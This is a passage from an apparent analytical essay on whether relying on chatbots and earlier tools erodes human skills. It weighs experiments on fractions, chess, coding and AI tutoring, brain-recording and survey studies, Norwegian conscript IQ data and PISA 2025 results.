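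Some past warnings may look false because people acted on them. Worries about calculators are one reason schools kept teaching written arithmetic and examiners set papers without calculators. Good results from classrooms that took these precautions can't show that the precautions were unnecessary. Kallel and El Louadi themselves say that past predictions failed because people and institutions adapted, which suggests that a society that stops worrying might not get the same result.

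Societies may also have less time to adapt. Writing took thousands of years to reach most of the world's population, and calculators took perhaps two decades to become common in schools. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, according to a survey that Margondai and colleagues cite. That is nearly double the share who had adopted the personal computer three years after it appeared.

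### What protected people, and whether chatbots leave it in place

If past tools did little harm because of the conditions in which people used them, we can learn more from those conditions than from the number of false alarms. Three conditions may have limited the harm: people learned the basics first, they still had to perform without the tool, and the tool did only one step of a larger task.

| Tool | Basics first? | Must people still perform unaided? | What the tool does | Unaided skill |
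|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Usually | Yes, in many school tests | One step | About the same, except perhaps in fourth grade |
| Search engine | Partly | Yes, in exams | Finds facts | Somewhat worse recall of facts people expect to find again |
| Satellite navigation | Seldom | No | Nearly the whole task | Worse in heavy users, on thin evidence |
| Chess and Go programs | Yes | Yes, in every tournament | The whole task, in training only | Better |

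Chess and Go players have improved even though programs can do everything a player does, which suggests that a tool can be safe without being limited to a single step. Navigation devices also do nearly the whole task, but the evidence on them points towards a loss of skill. The clearest difference is that tournament players have to perform without the machine, while most drivers never have to navigate without the device. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that whether people still need the skill themselves matters more than what the tool can do.

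This partly supports Russell and Frase, who both think the danger is that incentives disappear. It also gives their opponents an argument, because schools and professions can create incentives on purpose. An exam without chatbots rewards pupils who can reason and write alone, much as a tournament rewards players who can calculate alone.

Nearly all of today's adults left school before chatbots existed, so they learned the basics first. But a nine-year-old with a chatbot may resemble the fourth-graders in the calculator studies, except that the chatbot can also help with history and English. Schools could delay its use until pupils have learned to read closely and construct an argument, but it's harder to tell when a pupil has learned to reason than when they have learned long division.

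Unaided exams are still possible wherever someone supervises the room. Essays and projects done at home no longer show what pupils can do alone, so schools that rely on coursework have already lost much of this protection. The protection is weaker still outside education. Surgeons and lawyers pass exams before they start work, but most workers never have to show again that they could manage without their software. Airline pilots are an exception because they continue to practise and take checks in simulators.

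Chatbots aren't limited to one step of a task unless the user or the designer limits them. Kallel and El Louadi think this difference from earlier tools is the main reason the historical pattern might break. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, draw much the same distinction, although they accept that people have usually reorganised their thinking around new tools without ending up worse off.

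The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. People have always been able to get finished conclusions from other people, such as a doctor or a newspaper columnist, and most readers of an encyclopedia don't check its reasoning. Language models now provide conclusions on almost any subject, at any hour and at very little cost. This is a difference of degree, but it could be large enough to change how often people think a problem through.

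Checking a language model's answer is also harder than checking a calculator's. Ruthven and others recommend teaching pupils to estimate an answer before calculating it, so that they notice if the display is far off. A pupil who knows that 56 × 23 must be somewhere near 1,200 can reject an answer of 12,880 without being able to do the full multiplication. An argument about the causes of a war can't be checked as easily. Someone who can tell that such an argument is wrong usually knows enough to have made a fair attempt at writing one themselves.

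Chatbots have one advantage over earlier tools because they can answer questions, which Socrates complained that written words can't do. A reader who doesn't follow an explanation can ask for another, or ask what is wrong with their own. Gutoreva and colleagues think the danger comes from delegating without structure, and suggest that systems justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. Frankel quotes Clark's simpler advice to think about a subject before asking the machine. Chess players who want to improve already do this when they choose a move before looking at what the computer would have played.

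## Do people become less able after relying on chatbots?

Several research teams have tested this directly by giving some people a chatbot, taking it away, and comparing their work with that of people who never had one. People who got answers from the chatbot usually did somewhat worse once it was gone, while those who got only hints did about as well as people who never had it. The effects vary a lot between studies, though, and in one trial the people who had used AI did better. Nearly all the participants were pupils, students or paid volunteers, and there is much less evidence on experienced professionals.

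### Adults who lose a chatbot after ten minutes

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. They had loaded it with the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had had access to the chatbot solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 73% and skipped 11%.

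A flaw in the design probably exaggerated this gap. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers, so the check removed weak participants mainly from the group that worked alone. Together with an attention check, it removed 41 of the 163 people in that group and only six of the 191 who had GPT-5.

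The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. The exclusions then removed about one in eight people from each group. Liu and colleagues also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, in case the sudden change of screen had upset people. The chatbot group solved 71% of the last three problems, and the comparison group solved 77%. The chatbot group skipped 10% and the comparison group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

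Fixing the flaw cut the gap from 16 percentage points (0.42 SD) to six (0.19 SD). After the fix, the average chatbot user did worse than about 58% of the people who had worked alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several of these experiments, puts the harm Liu and colleagues found at about 0.42 SD, but the corrected figure is the better estimate for arithmetic.

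The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants answered five questions either with or without GPT-5, then three more on their own. The chatbot group got 76% of those three right, and the others got 89%. The chatbot group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance, though only 168 people remained after the exclusions.

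Adults don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so lost knowledge can't explain most of this. The comparison group may have benefited from practice, since they had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the chatbot group had been copying. The chatbot group may also have been less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. They also think people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so someone annoyed at losing the chatbot had little reason to keep trying, while a student in an exam would have more.

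At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of the chatbot group | Problems solved afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Comparison group, never offered it | – | 77% |

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the scores don't prove that asking for answers lowers performance by 12 points or that asking for hints barely affects it. Those who ignored the chatbot scored 89%, 12 points above the comparison group, though both groups worked unaided. The chatbot can't have caused that difference. The more able or conscientious people probably tended to ignore it, and the same sorting could explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers. All four groups did about equally well on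 the pretest, but its three easy problems can't measure ability or diligence well. Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

### Answers against hints

Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and her colleagues tested whether answers do more harm than hints by assigning nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey to three groups. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one group practised with a plain chat interface much like ChatGPT, another used a version that drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and the third had textbooks and other traditional resources. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to the team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

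During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better. Then everyone took a test without AI. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version only matched that group, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports.

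The hints therefore prevented the loss, but pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores gained no advantage on the test. A teacher who judged by the practice sessions would have thought both chatbots a great success. This is another example of the gap between aided and unaided capacity, this time in ordinary school lessons.

Hints can improve learning when the alternative is no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people learning algebra or statistics to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned more than those given none, and about as much as those given the tutors' hints. In the Turkish study, pupils without AI still had their books and notes, which may be why the pupils given hints learned no more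 than they did.

### A button that reveals the best move

Bastani later joined Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania in a longer experiment on chess. More than 200 members of chess clubs trained for 12 weeks on the same app. When a position contained an important move, the app alerted players without showing it, and explained the move afterwards if they missed it. According to Poulidis's *Research platform overview*, the only difference between the two groups was that one also had a button that revealed the best move on demand.

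Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with a button for AI help improved by 30%, while players without it improved by 64%. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This result is particularly important because most of the other experiments tested people within minutes or hours.

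The players knew that relying on help had a drawback. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Even so, requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 by the last, or one every three or four turns. Asking for help hurt players most in positions they could have solved with some effort. It did little damage when positions were trivial or hopelessly difficult.

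They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing the button made the training feel less rewarding. If improvement is proportional to games played, playing fewer games would by itself have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. That drop would account for a little under half of the gap. The rest would have to come from learning less in each game.

The earlier worry about a shrinking pool of experts would be milder if the ablest learners kept practising, but strong players in this experiment fell into the habit as readily as beginners. Motivation gave some protection. Players who had spent more hours on chess before the study lost less, though even they learned less than similar players without the button.

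Both groups improved, but the experiment had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether the players with the button would have done better with ordinary coaching. The app used a chess engine rather than a language model, although pressing the button is much like asking a chatbot for the answer.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using logical clues. Some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged, and the size of this deduction varied between groups. People with the smaller deduction asked for help about twice as often as those with the larger one. When everyone later worked alone, people who had never had help placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than they had at the start. The gain was 1.66 for the group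 with the larger deduction and 1.32 for the group with the smaller one.

The groups ranked in the order one would expect if help displaces learning, but the differences are small enough that chance could have produced them. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had had easy access to help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. Wu and colleagues also found that people who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, while how often they asked was not associated with improvement. People again chose how long to think, so this is only an association, but it fits the chess result, in which the damage came from skipping work the players could have done.

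### Programmers learning something new

Arithmetic, school mathematics and chess are not much like most people's jobs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied work closer to what a junior software engineer does in the first weeks of a job. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

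Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap of 0.74 standard deviations was much larger than in the corrected fractions experiment, and it was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The assistant didn't reliably save time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

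This is never-skilling on a small scale, and it affected the skill people need to check AI-written code. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so any commercial interest would have favoured the opposite result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people with the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

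| What people did | People | Average minutes on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
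| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The first and last rows are the most interesting because both groups let the AI write the code. The groups differed by about four and a half minutes and some follow-up questions. But the last group had only two people, and curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more from any kind of training. Asking questions afterwards looks promising, but an experiment would have to assign it at random to show that it works.

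Online experiments are harder to trust because participants may use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%, so for the main study they switched to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help on the final problems. The true harm is smaller than six points if some of the comparison group had their own chatbot open throughout, but larger if people who had just lost GPT-5 were quicker to open another one.

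### Why some trials find gains

Some experiments find no harm, or even a benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), who had 211 undergraduates learn about a technical topic and write an essay on it under supervision. Students with access to AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a later test without it, and most of the advantage remained after a week. Students who had the AI explain concepts gained the most. Those who had it write text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it, though here too the students chose their own approach. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) with 117 people, ChatGPT improved participants' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

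AI may help most when the topic is new, although that can't be the whole explanation, because Trio was new to the programmers too. Students facing an unfamiliar subject may get an explanation they couldn't have found alone, while adults doing fractions already know the method and need only apply it, so a chatbot has little to teach them. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a further experiment in which people researched a topic with either Google or an AI and then wrote advice for a friend from memory. Those with the AI spent less time learning and learned less, and readers found their advice less helpful. The AI had already summarised the sources for them, and doing that work themselves would have made them remember.

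Cash and colleagues also point to early evidence that AI can improve later unaided work when it comments on what people have written or gives them an example to imitate. In both cases the learner still has to do the writing.

Three trials of AI tutors in ordinary courses, all published in 2026, also produced conflicting results. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Khan Academy produced small gains, which were similar with and without an AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same course at a US university, across 30 instructors, and found that access to a tutor lowered final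 grades by 0.37 SD.

The trials differed in who decided when pupils would use the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions. In Tennessee, pupils seldom opened the tutor, so it could have had little effect, good or bad. The university result resembles the chess experiment, in which access on demand hurt learning. It would make sense if students used the tutor to get through assignments. However, a lower grade isn't quite the same as a lower score on an unaided test, because grades can also reflect coursework and marking.

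The effect probably also depends on what the AI replaced. The gain in Sierra Leone exceeded a year of typical progress, so a year of ordinary schooling there adds less than 0.26 SD. Pupils who normally learn so little have more to gain from any decent help than students at an American university. But the stronger pupils gained most, and the tutor may therefore have widened the differences between them. These three trials differed in country, learners' age and software, so we can't tell from them which difference was decisive. The Turkish and chess experiments are better evidence on that point because they changed only the kind of help.

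### Brain recordings and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues, probably did more than any other study to spread alarm about chatbots. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays over three sessions. Eighteen used a chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. They reported that chatbot users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and that 83% of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who switched from the chatbot to writing unaided still showed less brain connectivity than the researchers expected from unaided writers.

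Most of this is weak evidence of lost ability. Someone who lets a machine write an essay will do less mental work during the task and remember fewer sentences because they didn't compose them. Only the fourth session tested how chatbot users performed without the chatbot, and its 18 participants were split between people who stopped using it and people who started. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that other scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

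*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, makes more specific criticisms. By their calculation, the design needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna and her colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on connections between electrodes and didn't explain clearly how they corrected for running so many. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 "significant" results. Kosmyna's paper also contradicts itself on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who wrote without tools, which counts against the theory that every bit of outsourcing adds to a "cognitive debt". The experiment is better treated as a source of ideas for larger studies than as evidence of damage.

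Surveys have larger samples but can't show cause. Michael Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* presents this as one of the first large demonstrations that offloading mental work is linked to weaker reasoning. But people who find reasoning difficult may also be more likely to use AI for it, or something else could affect both AI use and critical thinking.

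Heavy AI users could score lower on a reasoning test than light users because they tend to be younger, even if AI has no effect on anyone's score. Suppose 100 young adults average 60 points and 100 older adults average 70. If 80 of the young adults and 20 of the older ones use AI heavily, the heavy users will average 62 points and the light users 68. Researchers can adjust for age, but they can't adjust for every difference between heavy and light users, especially differences they never measured.

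Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, people who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That may be a bad habit or a sensible response to easy tasks that AI does well. We can't tell which from workers' reports of how hard they thought, and neither explanation would show that anyone had become unable to think critically.

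### Experienced professionals

The experiments so far mainly concern people learning or practising a skill. A doctor with twenty years of experience already has the skill, so becoming less able would mean losing it. The main evidence that this happens is still the colonoscopy study from Poland, in which detection without AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

According to Cash and colleagues, the researchers looked back at the three months before the clinics introduced AI and the three months after. In the second period, doctors had the AI for a random selection of patients, and the 22.4% comes from the patients they examined without it. Random allocation makes it fair to compare patients seen with and without AI in the second period. But the result that suggests deskilling comes from comparing the two periods, and random allocation doesn't make that comparison fair.

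Margondai and colleagues list other objections besides the difference in patients between the two periods. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, and a hurried examination finds fewer growths. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of more advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, though both should have dropped if doctors had become worse at seeing growths. A study of 19 doctors could miss a real fall in advanced growths, which are less common, but its small size doesn't as easily explain the result for adenomas overall. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would have come to depend on it.

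Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. A doctor used to software marking suspicious spots may look less carefully when it is switched off. That would still be bad for patients that day, but attention could return within weeks of working without the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they have used throughout their careers.

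Aviation has a longer record. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual flying skills but did worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If the same pattern holds in other professions, a surgeon's manual skills would be less at risk than a physician's judgement, and judgement is the part of professional work that chatbots can most easily take over.

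Some professionals who use AI feel their own skills are weakening. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment, using interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved on standard measures. After a few months, though, staff began to say things like "My intuition is rusting", and some admitted approving plans without knowing why the AI had suggested them.

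Staff approving plans they don't understand is a concern whether or not their skills have declined. But Ehsan and colleagues recorded what people said and did with the AI, and didn't test whether they planned worse without it. Experts can overestimate or underestimate their own decline, and the staff in this study already had reasons to worry, since many saw AI as meant to sideline or replace them.

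### How long the losses last and how far they spread

Few studies test people again days or weeks later. The chess players' gap lasted for weeks, and QOSHE's *AI Didn't Break Learning; It Removed the Need to Try* (2026) describes a randomised trial at a Brazilian university in which 120 students studied with or without free use of AI. Those with it remembered 11% less after 45 days. Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found an advantage, most of which remained after a week. So the effects of AI on learning can last for at least a month or so. None of these trials followed anyone for a year or showed how quickly the people who had fallen behind could catch up.

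Liu and colleagues fear that small losses will add up over years of daily use. They might, but multiplying the short-run effect doesn't give the long-run one. If each ten-minute session took away another six percentage points, a person would be unable to solve any fractions after 13 sessions, which plainly doesn't happen. The losses must level off somewhere, but 15-minute experiments are too short to show where.

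Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months to look for longer-term effects. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. But each survey had between 21 and 36 participants, some people dropped out and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group. Participants could also use ChatGPT on the test problems, so we can't tell from their scores how their unaided ability changed.

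The claim that the damage spreads from particular skills to general intelligence is more doubtful. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic abilities, such as working memory and attention control. They expect people to lose skills they hand over entirely to AI. Basic abilities seem harder to improve or damage. People who train on memory exercises get better at those exercises and little else, so doing less mental exercise probably doesn't harm basic abilities much more than extra exercise improves them.

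Schooling is the exception, because it does seem to raise basic abilities a little. A few hours of memory games may be too little to have the effect that years of reading, writing and mathematics can have. If so, adults who have a chatbot write their reports would lose some skill at writing reports and not much else, while children who delegate most of their schoolwork could miss some of the general ability they would have gained from school. No experiment has yet followed children long enough to test this.

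## Are whole populations becoming less able, and is AI a cause?

The experiments covered small groups for a few months at most, so they can't show whether a whole country is losing ability. Showing that requires repeated tests of large samples. In many countries, average intelligence-test scores rose by roughly three points a decade for most of the twentieth century. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. It has since slowed or reversed in several countries.

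### Brothers in Norway

Some of the best evidence on the reversal comes from Norway, where the armed forces test young men's mental ability at about 18 or 19. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. The average score rose by nearly three points up to the 1975 birth year, then fell by about as much over the next fifteen birth years.

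One possible reason, and the premise of *Idiocracy*, is that less able parents have more children. Immigration could have a similar effect by changing which families' sons take the test. Comparing brothers can rule out both. The national average fell by about two points between those born in 1976 and those born in 1986. If it fell only because the mix of families had changed, two brothers born in those years should score about the same, since they have the same parents. If growing up in Norway had changed in a way that affected everybody, the younger brother should score about two points lower. The comparison also has to allow for birth order, because firstborn children tend to score slightly higher than their siblings.

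The differences between brothers matched the national trend both when scores rose and when they fell, so the film's hereditary mechanism doesn't explain the Norwegian decline. Bratsberg and Rogeberg report in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that less able men actually had fewer children than others, and that any genetic effect over the period was negligible.

The study also shows that a population's scores can fall within a generation. Three points is 0.2 SD, two thirds of the drop that halved the pool of potential experts in the earlier invented example. But the last of these men took the test around 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT, so something other than chatbots must have lowered their scores. Bratsberg and Rogeberg don't identify the specific cause. Changes in schooling are one possibility. The Norwegian test includes arithmetic, and Dutch pupils got worse at written arithmetic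 while improving at estimation, so a lower total score needn't mean that men had become less able at everything.

### What the latest surveys found

The broadest recent evidence comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round, and the OECD published the results on 8 September 2026. Pupils take the test without a chatbot, so their scores measure what they can do unaided.

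OECD (2026) reports that average scores in reading and mathematics were the lowest since the test began. The figures below are averages for OECD countries, in test points. They combine ten-year changes from that source with details from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

| Subject | When scores were highest | Change 2015–2025 | Change 2022–2025 | Rise in share below the basic level, 2015–2025 |
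|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2012 | −28 | −14 | 10 percentage points |
| Mathematics | Roughly level from 2003 to 2018 | −22 | −9 | 9 percentage points |
| Science | 2009 | −7 | −3 (could be chance) | 3 percentage points |

A typical 15-year-old gains about 20 points a year, so the fall in reading since 2015 amounts to nearly a year and a half of learning. This conversion is rough because the yearly gain ranges from around 25 points in the United Kingdom to around 10 in Serbia.

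One pupil in five is now below the basic level in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. These pupils struggle to understand simple texts and may have trouble working out a price from a unit cost. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, gives a broader figure of 29%, up from 25%, which includes 15-year-olds the test doesn't cover, such as those who have left school.

In the OECD foreword to the results, Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, also cites an estimate by Stanford researchers that bringing every American 15-year-old up to the basic level could add more than $40 trillion to the US economy over their working lives. Such estimates assume that people's own skills will matter to the economy about as much as they have in the past. Anyone who expects machines to do most of the reading and arithmetic would put the figure much lower.

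The best pupils have also got worse at reading. Since 2022, the score needed to be in the top 10% has fallen by 13 points, almost as much as the average. The calculation about the shrinking pool of experts assumed that everyone's scores would drop equally, which is roughly what happened in reading over these three years. In science, though, the top 10% have held steady since 2006 while the bottom 10% have got worse. A country could therefore have many more people who can't interpret a simple graph and still train as many scientists as before.

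The decline isn't universal either. Reading scores in the United Kingdom didn't change between 2022 and 2025, and Türkiye's rose by 16 points while Latvia's fell by 45. In participating countries outside the OECD, reading scores fell by 16 points over ten years and mathematics scores by only eight.

Adults have done somewhat better than teenagers. The OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Over about a decade, literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and elsewhere it stayed level or fell. Numeracy results were more mixed, with the largest gains in Finland and Singapore. Interviewers collected the data in 2022 and 2023, when few adults had used a chatbot for long, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the effect of AI.

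Adults' results improved in Finland and Denmark while 15-year-olds' reading scores fell, at a rate of 55 points a decade in Finland and 39 in Denmark. Most of the adults tested had left school long before the decline among pupils began. If today's pupils never catch up, the loss will take decades to show fully in surveys of adults.

### What the OECD says about AI

PISA also asked pupils how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of pupils in OECD countries used them at least weekly "to help me learn". The questionnaire also asked about using AI to summarise set texts, research new topics and draft written assignments. Only 14% of pupils had never or almost never used AI for any of these purposes, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

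Pupils who didn't use AI for the three specific tasks scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports the widest gap for drafting assignments, where pupils who never or almost never used AI averaged 509 points in science and those who used it nearly every day averaged 481. The article presents these results as some of the widest-ranging evidence yet that AI could be harming children's learning.

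The OECD itself cautions that these relationships "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use" and may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it. All the figures are correlations from a single year. Pupils who used AI weekly for general help with learning did about as well as non-users of similar family background, while daily and occasional users did worse. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said AI can strengthen learning if it doesn't replace effort. The experiments on individuals support that claim better than PISA does.

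Family background can't explain why non-users scored higher, because pupils who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes, which would normally lower their scores. But as with Gerlich's survey, people who find the work hard may use AI more, and there is a clear sign of this in the PISA data. For summarising and research, pupils who used AI no more than twice a year scored lower than those who used it between once a month and twice a week. Using AI twice a year can't noticeably harm a pupil's reading, so these pupils must have been weaker for other reasons.

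The national averages give another reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. If half of all pupils used AI for these tasks and it lowered each one's science score by 20 points, the average should have fallen by about ten points since 2022, when almost no pupils could have used a chatbot. It fell by three, which could be chance. Either something else raised science scores by around seven points, or most of the gap comes from differences between the pupils who use AI and those who don't.

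The OECD also reports that frequent AI users did slightly better if their lessons had included judging the quality of AI's answers. But richer pupils get such lessons more often, and once the OECD allowed for pupils' and schools' backgrounds, those who had practised this scored no higher on average than those who hadn't. The lessons may still be useful, but PISA provides little evidence that they protect pupils.

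### Did the decline start before chatbots?

Reading scores started falling after 2012, and Norwegian ability scores started falling nearly twenty years before that. Pupils sat the 2022 PISA tests before chatbots were widely used, so any fall up to that point must have had other causes. The fall before those tests accounted for half of the ten-year drop in reading and 13 of the 22 points lost in mathematics.

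The skills that declined before 2022 resemble the critical thinking skills that people now blame AI for weakening. Between 2018 and 2022, pupils' reading scores fell most on tasks that required them to evaluate a text or combine information from several places, and least on tasks that required them to find a single fact.

AI could still have made an existing decline worse. Reading scores fell by about one point a year between 2015 and 2018, nearly three points a year from then until 2022, and nearly five points a year since. The faster decline after 2022 is consistent with pupils starting to hand over their reading and writing to chatbots. This is the strongest evidence in PISA for blaming chatbots, but the pattern rests on only three test rounds, and the decline had already begun to speed up before chatbots arrived.

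The other subjects fit this explanation less well. Mathematics scores fell by almost four points a year between 2018 and 2022, but by only three a year after that, even though chatbots can do mathematics homework too. Science scores hardly fell, although pupils who have lost the ability to follow a long text should also do worse on a science test full of written questions.

If chatbots caused the whole 14-point fall in reading, and harmed only the 46% of pupils who used AI weekly to help them learn, each of those pupils would have had to lose about 30 points, or a year and a half of normal progress. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* points out that scores reflect everything a pupil has learned up to the age of 15, not only recent experience. These pupils had been at school for nine or ten years, and had lived with chatbots for less than three of them.

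Thirty points is about 0.3 SD, which is within the range of harm found in experiments. But most of those experiments tested people on material they had just been practising, whereas PISA tests reading in general. Many weekly users presumably ask for explanations as well as finished work. AI could plausibly have contributed a few points to the fall, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

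### Did heavier users fall further?

If chatbots were a major cause, scores should have fallen most where pupils use them most. The OECD hasn't published that comparison in full, but it describes AI use in several high-scoring education systems. It contrasts Korea and Singapore, which have large national programmes for digital learning, with Japan and Estonia, where pupils use AI less often for schoolwork. Use in Chinese Taipei is also relatively low. Schleicher lists how these systems' scores changed between 2022 and 2025.

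| Education system | AI use for schoolwork | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Higher | −15 | −5 | −2 |
| Singapore | Higher | −8 | −12 | −2 |
| Japan | Lower | −13 | −10 | −9 |
| Estonia | Lower | −12 | −2 | +1 |
| Chinese Taipei | Lower | −7 | −1 | +2 |

Reading scores fell by an average of 11.5 points in the two systems with higher use and 10.7 points in the three with lower use, which is nearly the same. Mathematics scores fell about twice as far in the higher-use group, but that difference depends heavily on Singapore. Five systems are too few to settle the question, but these results make it unlikely that AI use is the main reason scores fell further in some countries than in others.

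A comparison of rich and poor pupils gives more reason to suspect AI. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among pupils from advantaged homes and by only four among those from disadvantaged homes. The differences in mathematics and science are similar, and advantaged pupils also use AI more often. Schleicher calls the fall among wealthier pupils the biggest surprise in the results, though he is comparing 2025 with 2018, a period that includes four years without chatbots.

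The difference is probably too large for AI use alone to explain. If the harm were proportional to use, advantaged pupils would have to use chatbots about five times as much as disadvantaged ones. They can't be five times as likely to be users, since 86% of all pupils use chatbots for at least one purpose. A fivefold difference in harmful uses, such as having chatbots write essays, is conceivable, but nothing in the published results shows one. This is worth investigating because no other group comparison in PISA points so clearly towards AI.

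### The pandemic, phones and other suspects

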